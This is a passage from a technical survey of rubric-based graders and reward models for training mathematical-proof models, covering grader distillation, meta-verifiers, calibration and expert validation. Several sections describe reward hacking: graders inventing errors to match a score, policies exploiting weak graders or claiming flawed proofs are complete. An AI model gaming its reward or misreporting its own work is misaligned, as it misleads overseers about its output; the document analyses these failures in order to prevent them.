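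Outside mathematics, *QUBRIC* (2026) reports training runs that differed only in the judge. A judge with 32 billion parameters was competitive with one of 235 billion and with a leading proprietary model. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a design that needs even less compute, in which a simple classifier attached to a frozen model estimates the probability that an answer meets each criterion.

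A grader that developers run themselves also stays the same for as long as they need it. Anthropic has retired Claude Sonnet 4, which judged some of the main results in *QUBRIC*. The drawback is that weaker graders are easier to exploit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training against GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as much exploitation as training against GPT-OSS-120B.

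### Learning from Gemini's scores

Mang and colleagues started with their roughly 9,000 problems and rubrics, and built the RRM in five steps:

1. They collected several solutions to each problem from a weak model, their baseline, and a strong one, Gemini-2.5-Pro. Gemini's solutions added more examples of good work.
2. Gemini scored every solution against the rubric. It gave a reason and points for each criterion, then a total from 0 to 10.
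3. They resampled the data to spread the totals more evenly across the scale.
4. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base to write an analysis and a score when given the problem, the rubric and a solution.
5. They trained this grader for another 400 steps with PPO, rewarding it for scores close to Gemini's.

The resampling in step 3 lowers the average reward for always guessing the most common score. Suppose 70% of the solutions deserve a 2 and the rest deserve a 9. A grader that always answers 2 earns an average of 0.79 under the reward in step 5. If the two scores are equally common, the same grader earns only 0.65.

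Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, measured how an unbalanced training set affects a grader. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to grade university-level proofs and tested it on 94 proofs it hadn't seen. When they added difficult examples, most of them invalid, the grader caught more invalid proofs (79.8%, up from 72.1%) but accepted fewer valid ones (56.8%, down from 66.1%). After they also added about 1,200 valid proofs, made by repairing flawed ones, it accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and caught 77.0% of invalid ones.

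Steps 4 and 5 teach different things. Fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce Gemini's whole text, and the total is only a token or two out of hundreds. If the right total is 8, fine-tuning also penalises a leaning toward 7 as much as a leaning toward 0. The PPO stage rewards only the score:

R = 1 − |predicted score − Gemini's score| / 10

A prediction of 7 now earns 0.9 and a prediction of 0 earns 0.2. The grader can also try different analyses, and training reinforces those that lead to more accurate scores. A reward based on absolute error also affects calibration, because it favours predicting the median of the plausible scores.

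Mang and colleagues tested the grader on held-out solutions before and after PPO. They measured accuracy as the distance from Gemini's score, and stability as the largest variation among five gradings of the same solution. PPO significantly improved both. An unstable grader makes the policy's rewards depend partly on luck, because the same solution can get a 5 one time and an 8 the next.

Accuracy here means agreement with Gemini, so the result depends on how accurate Gemini's scores are. People checked 1,320 of those scores and judged 1,301 accurate (98.6%), 12 too high and 7 too low. But they checked whether Gemini had followed the rubric, so a score could pass even if the rubric left out an important step.

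If most high-scoring solutions come from Gemini and most low-scoring ones from the small model, a grader can do fairly well by recognising Gemini's style, even when the scores are balanced. Measuring accuracy separately on each model's solutions would show whether the grader had learned this shortcut.

### Is it the rubric or the teacher?

Mang and colleagues compared the RRM with an ordinary Qwen3-4B model whose prompt listed the six kinds of false positive. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flawed solutions that a grader flags with the share of its flags that are correct. The RRM scored 0.693 and the ordinary model 0.549.

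This doesn't show that rubrics caused the improvement. The RRM had a rubric for each problem, but it had also been trained on thousands of scores from Gemini, a much stronger model, and the ordinary Qwen3-4B had neither. A small grader trained on Gemini's scores but given no rubrics might have done just as well.

Mang and colleagues acknowledge this and give three reasons to value the rubrics anyway. Marking against explicit criteria is easier than judging a solution from scratch, other graders can use the same rubrics, and people can read and correct them. Ma and colleagues' experiments give some support to the first reason, since the same grader came closer to expert scores with a marking scheme than with only a reference solution. Jia and colleagues' training results also improved more when they added rubrics than when they added a judge without rubrics.

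A direct test would have Gemini score the complete solutions in the training data again, this time without rubrics, and then train a second small grader on the new scores. Any difference between the two graders would come from the rubrics. The rescoring should cost about as much as step 2 did. Mang and colleagues call scoring without rubrics too expensive, but their estimate is for scoring every step, which this test doesn't require.

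*ActReview* (2026), a paper on training models to write peer reviews, includes controls of this kind. It compares rubrics written for each case with one rubric for the whole task, and with a judge that scores a few general qualities directly.

### Learning from expert scores

To train DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, Shao and colleagues used a grader that learned from human experts rather than from a stronger model. It grades all proofs with one general rubric and without a reference solution, because they want it to work eventually on open problems, which have none. They argue that people can find mistakes in a proof without knowing a correct one.

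DeepSeekMath-V2 uses 17,503 problems from contests on the website Art of Problem Solving, favouring olympiads and other problems that explicitly ask for a proof. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs. Its first attempts were short and full of errors, so it was prompted to revise them over several rounds. Experts scored a random sample of the proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatal errors). Under the rubric, citing a published result doesn't replace proving it, so a proof that relies on such a citation can't score 1.

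The experts supplied scores but no example analyses to imitate. The grader started as a DeepSeek model already fine-tuned on mathematics and code, and learned to grade through reinforcement learning with GRPO. Its reward was the product of a format reward and a score reward. The format reward was 1 if the response contained the required phrases and a score in the right place, and 0 otherwise. The score reward was 1 − |predicted score − expert score|, the same idea as the RRM's reward on a three-level scale.

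### Right scores for invented reasons

Shao and colleagues noticed a loophole in this reward. If an expert gave a proof 0.5, the grader could invent a sign error in line three, also give 0.5, and earn the full reward. The reward didn't depend on whether the error existed, so flawed grading could produce a false positive, just as flawed mathematics can.

Kong and colleagues found that leading models not specially trained to grade often reject invalid proofs for the wrong reasons. They asked models to judge 888 proofs and compared the stated reasons with experts' notes. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% with reasons that matched the experts' well enough. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore rested on wrong or incomplete reasons. A language model compared the reasons, and its judgments agreed with human assessments 96.7%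 of the time.

The RRM's PPO stage has the same loophole, since its reward also depends only on the score. Fine-tuning on Gemini's analyses gives the grader a better starting point, and the rubric lists what to look for, but PPO doesn't penalise the grader if it starts inventing criticisms.

The accuracy of a grader's analysis matters in training even when the policy receives only the score. A grader that doesn't find the real errors must base its scores on something else, such as style, which the policy can learn to imitate. The analysis also matters directly when the policy uses it to revise a proof, since an invented error could make the policy change a correct step.

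### Checking the criticism

To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier, a model that grades the grader's analysis. Experts first rated a set of analyses as 1, 0.5 or 0, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their ratings. It checks whether each reported fault exists and whether the faults justify the score. An analysis gets 0 if all the faults it reports are false and 0.5 if only some are.

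The grader's new reward is a product of three parts:

reward = format × score × meta

The parts can't make up for each other, so an accurate score earns nothing if every criticism is false. Suppose an expert gave a proof 0.5 because of one small mistake, and the grader's response has the right format:

| What the grader reports | Its score | Score reward | Meta reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
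| The real mistake | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The real mistake and an invented one | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only an invented mistake | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No mistakes | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Under the old reward, a grader that couldn't find the mistake in a proof earned 1 for inventing one and 0.5 for reporting none. The new reward gives 0 for inventing a mistake and still gives 0.5 for reporting none. But if the proof has a fatal error, both choices earn 0, so the grader has no incentive to be honest.

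The analysis in the last row of the table misses the mistake but still gets a meta reward of 1. This is deliberate, because the meta-verifier only has to check the faults an analysis reports, which is easier than searching a whole proof. Its instructions are to accept any analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof has obvious ones. The score reward handles missed errors.

After this training, the average quality of the grader's analyses on held-out proofs, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the grader's own scores stayed the same. Because the meta-verifier's judgements were also part of the reward, some of the improvement may come from the grader learning what the meta-verifier accepts. Expert ratings of the new analyses would be better evidence of their quality.

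The unchanged accuracy suggests that checking the reasons made the analyses more trustworthy without improving the scores. Kong and colleagues, however, found a small improvement in the verdicts when the reward covered the reasons as well as the verdict. The grader trained this way caught 72.1% of invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% for one rewarded for the verdict alone, and accepted slightly more of the valid ones. The test set had 94 proofs, so the difference is five proofs at most.

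Their reward was also stricter. They had expert notes on the errors in each proof, so their meta-verifier could penalise an analysis for overlooking an error as well as for inventing one. The stricter reward may explain why their verdicts improved, but writing such notes takes experts much more work than giving each proof a single score.

### Labelling new proofs automatically

Mang and colleagues froze the RRM before training the policy. They point out that as the policy improves, a fixed grader may undervalue sound arguments unlike those it was trained on. Shao and colleagues instead alternated between training the grader and the policy. In each round, the policy started from the grader's weights, and its new proofs provided harder examples for the next grader.

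Those examples needed scores, and finding subtle errors takes experts a long time. Shao and colleagues first gave the experts several model-written analyses of each proof to speed up their work. They then automated the process:

1. The grader analyses the same proof many times, independently.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks it several times. The analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
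3. If enough valid analyses give the lowest score that appears, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis reports a genuine fault, the proof gets 1.
5. Any other proof goes to an expert or is left out.

Suppose each analysis has a 30% chance of finding a certain flaw. The chance that at least one of eight independent analyses finds it is 94%. If the procedure requires at least two to find it, the chance is 74%. Repetition can turn a grader that usually misses a flaw into a fairly reliable source of labels. Requiring agreement also protects against a single mistaken criticism. If one of the eight analyses gives a 0 and the others give 0.5 or 1, the proof doesn't automatically get a 0, because only one analysis supports that score.

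The calculation assumes that the analyses are independent, but they all come from the same model. If the model always misses a certain kind of error, eight analyses are no better than one. A proof with that error gets a 1, and the next grader learns that such proofs are correct. The policy shares the grader's weights, so it may also be prone to making the errors that the grader misses.

In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report good agreement with experts in quality checks, but they don't give a rate. The most informative figure would be agreement on proofs where the grader had found no fault, because a shared blind spot would go unnoticed there.

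### Rewarding honest self-grading

Shao and colleagues wanted the policy to find its own mistakes and fix them before giving a final answer, so they based its reward on more than the grader's score. When they asked it to write and evaluate a proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate grader easily found errors.

They therefore made the policy follow each proof with an analysis and a score of its own, and they rewarded both:

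reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-grading reward)

The proof score comes from the grader. The self-grading reward is the product of two things: how close the policy's own score is to the grader's, and the meta-verifier's rating of its analysis. With the right format, the rewards work out as follows:

| Proof, according to the grader | What the policy says about it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
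| Complete | Correctly gives itself 1 | 1.00 |
| Complete | Invents faults and gives itself 0.5 | 0.76 |
| Minor errors | Admits them and gives itself 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Minor errors | Claims it is complete | 0.50 |
| Fatal errors | Admits them and gives itself 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal errors | Claims it is complete | 0.00 |

Honest self-grading always raises the reward, but a better proof raises it more. Depending on the self-grading, a complete proof earns at least 0.76, a proof with minor errors earns between 0.38 and 0.62, and one with fatal errors earns at most 0.24. These ranges don't overlap as long as the weight on self-grading is less than half the weight on the proof. With equal weights, a fatally flawed proof with an honest self-assessment would earn 0.5, the same as a complete proof whose self-assessment earns nothing.

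However, the grader's judgment determines whether the policy's report counts as honest. If the grader misses an error, the policy gets full marks for claiming the proof is complete and loses marks for reporting the error.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system, from NVIDIA, that reached the gold-medal threshold at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) without a reward for self-grading. The team largely followed DeepSeekMath-V2's reward design but gave the proof a weight of 1 and the self-grading a weight of 0. Their system combined three versions of a model and used separate gradings to decide which proofs to revise. The result shows that a strong system doesn't need a reward for self-grading, though the reward might still have helped this one.

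### Who marked the results

DeepSeekMath-V2's best-known results come from human experts, but its own grader marked some of the others:

| Test | Result | Marked by |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved (83.3% of points) | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another (73.8%) | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, a contest for undergraduates | 11 of 12 solved, minor errors in the other (118 of 120 points) | Experts |
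| IMO-ProofBench, basic set | 99.0% | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, advanced set | 61.9% | Experts |
| 91 problems in the style of a Chinese high school contest | Better than GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro in all five subject areas | Its own grader |
| 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist | Proofs improved as the model revised them | Its own grader |

The two olympiad scores are at gold-medal level, and the best human score on the same Putnam was 90. The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble* reports the IMO-ProofBench figures from DeepSeek's chart of human evaluations.

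The contest results depended on a large search as well as training. The system began with 64 proofs per problem and analysed each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. Experts marked only the proof the grader ranked highest. Their marks are good evidence that the grader can help find a correct proof, but they don't show how often it accepts a wrong one.

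The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro is weaker evidence because DeepSeekMath-V2 had been trained to score well with this grader, or earlier versions of it, and the other two models had not. The shortlist results have a similar problem. The proofs that the policy rated highest did much better than average, but the policy had learned to predict this same grader's scores.

Even a grader that wasn't used in training can score proofs too high. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale to grade DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs for the advanced set of IMO-ProofBench. The average score over 64 gradings was 73.8%, compared with 61.9% from experts.

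Moshkov and colleagues saw a smaller gap at IMO 2026, where official graders gave their system 30 of 42 points. Their own grading models had estimated about 32, as had a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where the system earned one point each and both groups of models gave its proofs too much credit. Using graders from other companies therefore didn't correct the mistake.

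## Checking whether the scores are calibrated

Whether over-crediting like that at IMO 2026 matters depends on how developers use the scores. Ranking several solutions to one problem is easier for a grader than deciding that every solution above a certain score is sound. Researchers use "calibrated" for both purposes, and it can mean at least three things.

### Ordering, scale and probability

| Property | Definition | Test |
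|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Solutions with higher scores are more often sound | Draw one sound and one flawed solution at random, many times, and count how often the sound one scores higher |
| Common scale | The grader's 6 means the same as an expert's 6 | Average the differences between the grader's scores and the experts', with their signs (bias) and without (average error) |
| Probability | Of the solutions that score 8 out of 10, 80% are sound | Group the solutions by score and compare each score with the share of its solutions that are sound |

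The ordering test measures the AUC (area under the curve), which is 0.5 for a grader that scores at random and 1 for a grader that always scores sound solutions above flawed ones. A tie counts as half a correct ordering.

A grader can rank solutions well and still use the scale very differently from an expert. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve language models scored 977 Brazilian school essays from 0 to 1,000. The models' correlations with the human marks were similar, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores ranged from 189 points below the human average to 30 points above it. For mathematics exams, *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) recommends reporting both error and rank measures rather than correlation alone.

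The probability test produces a reliability table. Suppose a grader scores 100 solutions, 40 of them sound, and uses only three scores:

| Score | Solutions | Sound | Share sound if the score were a probability | Actual share sound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 4 | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| 6 | 30 | 12 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 10 | 30 | 24 | 100% | 80% | 20 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of solutions in each group. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the formula is

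ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share sound in group b − average score in group b|

where n_b is the number of solutions in group b and n is the total. Here the ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.16. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) uses the same formula, with ten groups of equal width, to compare graders' confidence in their marks with their accuracy.

A low ECE doesn't make a grader useful. In the example, 40% of the 100 solutions are sound, so a grader that gave them all a 4 would have an ECE of 0 but an AUC of 0.5.

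The scale and probability tests can also conflict. A solution that completes six tenths of a proof deserves a 6, and an expert would always give it one. But every such solution is incomplete, so 0% of them are sound, not the 60% that the probability test requires. A grader that matched the experts perfectly would therefore fail that test. Developers have to decide whether the score stands for the amount of good work in a solution or the chance that the whole solution is sound.

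*RAR²* (2026) found that greedy decoding, in which the judge always picks the most probable next token, made verdicts more consistent but lowered agreement with experts by more than 15%.

### What the RRM's scores mean

Yuan, Mang and colleagues, who developed the RRM, compared its scores with the share of solutions that were false positives. Of the solutions that scored 0, 98.2% were flawed, compared with 17.6% of those that scored 10. The scores are clearly useful for ranking solutions, but a 10 doesn't guarantee that a solution is sound.

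Yuan and colleagues also used the score to detect flaws, flagging every solution below a threshold. The best threshold was a perfect score, so they flagged even solutions that scored 9. The RRM's F1 score of 0.693 comes from this threshold. A detector that flags everything would have an F1 of 0.52 if 35% of the solutions were flawed. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the best result in the same experiment, which gives the RRM a slight advantage over the ordinary Qwen3-4B model, since that model answers only yes or no and has no threshold to adjust.

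The choice of threshold also limits how far a score of 9 can be trusted. Flagging an extra group of solutions raises F1 only if the fraction of them that are flawed exceeds half the current F1. Flagging the 9s raised F1, so at least 35% of them must have been flawed, assuming that the comparison pooled all the solutions and included some 9s.

| RRM score | Share sound if the score were a probability | Actual share sound |
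|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.8% |
| 9 | 90% | 65% at most |
| 10 | 100% | 82.4% |

The top scores are too high when read as probabilities. The ECE also depends on how many solutions received each score, so you can't calculate it from these three rows alone.

The abstract of the preprint's second version describes the rewards as "fine-grained, calibrated". The abstract that Yuan and colleagues published in July 2026 omits "calibrated", although the body of the paper still uses it. The flaw rates justify the word only in the sense that solutions with higher scores are flawed less often.

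### Whose labels?

Yuan and colleagues don't specify who decided which solutions were flawed in this comparison. Just before it, they adopt Gemini-2.5-Pro as the judge of false positives for the rest of their analysis, so the labels probably came from Gemini. They had tested this judge on 859 solutions that people had also labelled:

| | Gemini accepts | Gemini flags |
|---|---|---|
| People accept | 462 | 93 |
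| People find a flaw | 9 | 295 |

Gemini missed only 3% of the flawed solutions, but it flagged 17% of the sound ones. Of its 388 flags, 93 (24%) were on solutions that people accepted, although Yuan and colleagues write that it "makes very few spurious accusations". Their reported F1 of 0.90 for Gemini measures how well it recognises sound solutions. Its F1 for finding flaws, which is what the RRM's 0.693 measures, is 0.85.

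The most important number in the comparison is the 17.6% of full-mark solutions that Gemini flagged, but false alarms alone could account for nearly all of it. At its usual false-alarm rate of 17%, Gemini would have flagged about that share even if every one of these solutions had been sound.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard correction for this kind of error, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from epidemiology. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the fact that the flagged solutions are a mixture of real flaws the judge detects and sound solutions it wrongly accuses. Solving for the true rate gives

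true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For the full marks this is (0.176 − 0.168) / (0.970 − 0.168), or about 1%.

That estimate is probably too low. The correction assumes that Gemini makes errors as often on full-mark solutions as on the 859 in the table. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a mismatch in error rates can bias the result, especially with a weak judge. The RRM learned to score from Gemini, so the solutions it gives full marks are likely to be ones in which Gemini finds few faults. If Gemini's false-alarm rate on them were 8%, the true flaw rate would be about 11%, and with no false alarms it would be 18%. At a score of 0, the formula gives an impossible 101%, which may be sampling error or another sign that the judge's error rates vary with the score.

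If Gemini produced the labels, anywhere from about 1% to 18% of the solutions the RRM gave full marks could be flawed. Expert judgements of 200 full-mark solutions would resolve most of this uncertainty. If the experts found flaws in 10% of them, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way.

The choice of reference labels made a similar difference in a study of search results. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) converted a language model's judgements of documents into probabilities of relevance. The ECE was 0.017 against the model's own answers to yes-or-no questions about the documents, but 0.054 against grades from 46 human annotators.

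### Following the rubric and finding the flaw

The 98.6% accuracy of Gemini's scores measures only how often they followed the rubric, so it is compatible with flaws in up to one in six of the solutions that the RRM gave full marks. For a full mark to indicate a sound solution, the rubric must also require everything the argument needs, and the small grader must reproduce Gemini's scores.

Suppose a solution divides by x without ruling out x = 0, and the rubric doesn't mention that check. If the solution meets all the criteria, Gemini correctly gives it 10 under the rubric, and the person checking the score marks it as accurate, even though the solution is a false positive.

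Yuan and colleagues recognise this problem. When they analysed which types of error remained after training, they left out false positives that Gemini had given a perfect score, because a rubric reward can't correct them. A small grader that copied Gemini flawlessly would also give them full marks. Better grader training can reduce only the errors that arise when the RRM's score differs from Gemini's.

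### Absolute error teaches the median

The RRM and Shao and colleagues' grader both learned from rewards based on absolute error, which also affects what their scores mean.

Consider a proof that experts would score 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, perhaps because they disagree about whether a step needs more justification. The grader's expected rewards are:

| Grader's answer | Reward from absolute error | Reward from squared error |
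|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Under absolute error, the grader does best by answering 1, as if there were no doubt. Raising the answer slightly brings it closer to every possible expert score above it and further from every one below. This reduces the expected error until scores above and below are equally likely, so the best answer is the median. Squared error penalises large misses more heavily, which makes the mean the best answer. The mean here is 0.6, but if the grader can use only three scores, its best answer is 0.5.

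Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed that the choice of error measure can change which forecaster scores better. In a simulation of a volatile asset whose value was usually small but occasionally very large, one forecaster knew the true mean for each day and another always predicted 0.05. The constant forecast had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) but a much higher squared error (7.61 against 5.07).

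Suppose Gemini would give one solution a 10 with probability 0.55 and another a 10 with probability 0.95, and would otherwise give each a 4. The median score is 10 for both, so expected absolute error is lowest when both get full marks. Training a grader on squared error would instead encourage scores near the means, 7.3 and 9.7, which distinguish the two solutions. This could be one reason why the RRM gives full marks to some flawed solutions, but finding out would require comparing its scores with repeated scores from Gemini.

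*REAL* (2026) trains language-model judges with reinforcement learning designed for numerical scores and reports better correlations. It builds on earlier work that used squared error and the expected score. A grader trained with squared error learns the probability that a solution is sound only if its targets are 1 for sound solutions and 0 for flawed ones. If the targets are Gemini's rubric scores, it learns Gemini's average rubric score instead. With targets of 1 and 0, the average squared error is the Brier score, a common measure of how good a set of probabilities is.

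### Which errors change the training signal

A grader can fail the scale and probability tests badly and still be a good source of rewards, because GRPO compares each score only with others for the same problem. Suppose four solutions deserve 4, 6, 6 and 8:

| Grader's scores | Average error | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 6, 6, 8 (correct) | 0 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| 6, 8, 8, 10 (all two points too high) | 2 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
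| 5, 6, 6, 7 (squeezed together) | 0.5 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| 8, 6, 6, 8 (worst solution four points too high) | 1 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |

The extra two points cancel out, and squeezing the scores together shrinks the differences and the standard deviation by the same factor. *ViRA* (2026) proves more generally that GRPO's advantages stay the same if all the rewards in a group are multiplied by the same positive number and shifted by the same amount.

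Over-crediting only the worst solution makes training reinforce it as strongly as the best one and push the policy away from the two in the middle, which the grader scored correctly. This happens even though the average error is half that of the grader that gave everyone two extra points. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) explains that GRPO's normalisation limits the size of any one advantage but spreads the effect of a single wrong reward across the whole group.

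Random errors in the scores are most likely to give a solution's advantage the wrong sign when the solution is near the middle of its group. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses how often this happens, assuming that the errors are independent and normally distributed. If the errors have the same standard deviation as the true scores in a group of eight, the advantage has the wrong sign about 14% of the time for a solution one standard deviation from the mean, and about 30% of the time for a solution half a standard deviation from it.

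Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small score differences when the solutions are almost equally good. If seven solutions score 7 and one scores 8, the 8 gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone right answer among seven wrong ones under an outcome reward. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) identifies the same problem in training recommendation systems: when the reward differences are no larger than the noise, the advantages are still full-sized, but chance determines their signs.

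At the other extreme, a grader that gives every solution the same high score does not help rank them. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves this for a reward that combines a judge's score with a test of whether the reasoning leads to a successful result. If the judge's score is constant within a group, the ranking depends only on the test.

GRPO therefore needs good ordering within each problem, which the RRM's flaw rates don't measure directly because they combine solutions to many problems. A grader could give 10 to every solution of an easy problem and 0 to every solution of a hard one. If most solutions to the easy problem are sound and nearly all solutions to the hard one are flawed, the flaw rate will be much lower at a score of 10 than at a score of 0, as it is for the RRM. But GRPO would learn nothing from these scores, because all solutions to the same problem get the same score.

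The RRM probably does better than this, since it reads each solution and compares it with a rubric, but confirming that requires a separate AUC for each problem that has both sound and flawed solutions. Schmidt and colleagues' results show that scores can order the items within a group without being comparable between groups. Their model's original scores ranked the documents for each search query, but the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade was only 0.538. Putting all the queries on one scale raised the correlation to 0.795 without changing the order within any query.

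Scoring each solution on its own may also make errors within a group more likely. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V₁*, argue that scores given in isolation have no common scale and often overrate plausible but wrong solutions, the kind of error in the last row of the table. Having models compare their own solutions in pairs instead improved the accuracy of the selected solutions by up to 10%. Those models had no problem-specific rubric, though. A rubric gives the RRM a fixed standard for all solutions to a problem, which should reduce these errors.

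Yuan and colleagues trained their policy with PPO rather than GRPO. PPO's value network can learn to expect high scores on a certain kind of problem, so a constant excess should mostly cancel, as it does in GRPO. Over-crediting one bad solution is still as harmful as it is in GRPO.

### Correcting the scores with expert marks

When a score needs a fixed meaning, developers can recalibrate it. They have experts mark a sample of solutions that the grader has also scored, fit a rule that converts the grader's scores into expert marks or probabilities, and test the rule on other solutions. The simplest rule subtracts the grader's average bias. A linear rule also stretches or compresses the scale. A more flexible rule gives each score its own replacement, but fitting it takes more data.

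In the example with 100 solutions, the third approach would replace the scores 2, 6 and 10 with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. This would reduce the ECE from 0.16 to 0 on the solutions used to fit the rule, though the ECE would usually be higher on new solutions.

Sunkavalli measured how well such corrections work on the Brazilian essays. The error here is the root mean squared error on essays that weren't used for fitting, averaged over the models:

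| Correction | Essays with human marks | Error (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Subtract the average bias | 10 | 167 |
| Subtract the average bias | 30 | 162 |
| Subtract the average bias | 100 | 160 |
| Linear | 100 | 154 |
| Match the whole distribution of scores | 100 | 178 |

Ten marked essays provided most of the improvement. The most flexible method did worse than subtracting a single number because it overfitted the small sample. Every correction left most of the error in place, because the models also ranked the essays differently than people did.

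The remaining error matters most near a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, one of the harshest models wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, judged by their human marks. Subtracting its average bias, estimated from 100 essays, cut this to 10%, but the model then wrongly passed another 16%, so about a quarter of its pass/fail decisions were still wrong.

A single correction can also fail when a grader is too generous to weak work and too harsh on strong work. Sunkavalli found this pattern on two of four sets of English essays and the opposite pattern on another. The offset can also change over time. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5 as the marker, the average score on the same essays dropped by 133 points. The RRM's weights stay fixed, but the policy's solutions change during training, so a correction fitted to early solutions may not hold for later ones.

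Subtracting a bias or applying a linear correction makes no difference for GRPO, because the advantages don't change. A nonlinear correction can help by changing the relative distances between scores. Suppose three solutions score 0, 9 and 10. Their advantages are −1.41, +0.59 and +0.82, so the 9 is reinforced nearly as much as the 10. If the actual shares of sound solutions at those scores are 1.8%, 65% and 82.4%, using the shares as rewards changes the advantages to −1.38, +0.44 and +0.94, which widens the gap between the 9 and the 10.

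All these corrections are monotone, meaning that they never reverse the order of two scores, so they can't repair a wrong order. In the group scored 8, 6, 6 and 8, no monotone rule can put the over-credited solution below the two 6s or separate it from the good solution that also scored 8. In the example with 100 solutions, the AUC is 0.825 both before and after recalibration, and the six flawed solutions that scored 10 get 0.8, the same as the 24 sound ones. To tell them apart, the grader needs information that the score doesn't contain, such as a criterion missing from the rubric or an error that its analysis overlooked.

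## Measuring a grader against expert markers

Developers need expert marks both to recalibrate a grader and to test it. Experts don't always agree with each other, so a careful validation first measures how much they agree.

### How the experts mark

Ma and colleagues recruited five experts with experience of national olympiads or the Putnam contest. Two of them first marked the same 108 proofs independently, then discussed their differences and settled rules for unusual cases. For ProofBench itself, 41% of the 435 proofs went to two experts, whose marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. When a pair differed by more, they discussed the proof. They had to agree on whether it was wrong (0), made partial progress (1–3), was nearly complete (4–6) or was fully correct (7), and then on the exact mark.

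The experts differed by two points or more on about one in eight of the proofs that had more than one marker. The other 257 proofs had only one marker. If a second expert had disagreed with the first equally often, about 32 of those proofs would have gone to discussion, and some would probably have received a different mark.

The experts also worked in shared rooms and could consult an AI-generated judgement of each proof. An expert who reads the judgement may shift their mark toward it, which would make both the other experts and the AI graders look more accurate. Hiding the judgement until the expert had entered a mark would avoid this.

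### What each measure misses

Researchers usually report several measures of agreement, because each one hides some kinds of error:

| Measure | What it is | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | The average distance between the grader's score and the expert's | Whether the errors are many small ones or a few large ones |
| Bias | The average of grader score minus expert score | Errors in opposite directions, which cancel out |
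| Share within one point | How often the two scores differ by at most one | How bad the other errors are, and the difference between a 6 and a complete proof |
| Rank agreement (Kendall's tau) | How often the grader puts two proofs of the same problem in the experts' order | Scores that are all too high or too low |
| Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) | Agreement corrected for chance, with large gaps penalised most | The direction of the errors; it also depends on how varied the marks are |

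QWK compares the grader's errors with the errors it would make if someone shuffled its scores among the proofs:

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared difference after shuffling)

The second average covers every possible pairing of a grader's score with an expert's mark. A perfect grader gets 1, and a grader whose scores are unrelated to the proofs gets about 0.

Suppose experts give six proofs of one problem 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, and three graders score them:

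| Grader's scores | Average error | Bias | Within one point | Tau | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 1 | +1 | 100% | 1 | 0.90 |
| 6, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 1 | +1 | 83% | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1.83 | +0.17 | 33% | undefined | 0 |

The first two graders have the same average error and the same bias, but the first would be harmless under GRPO, while the second gives a worthless proof the top score. The third has the smallest bias but can't tell the proofs apart.

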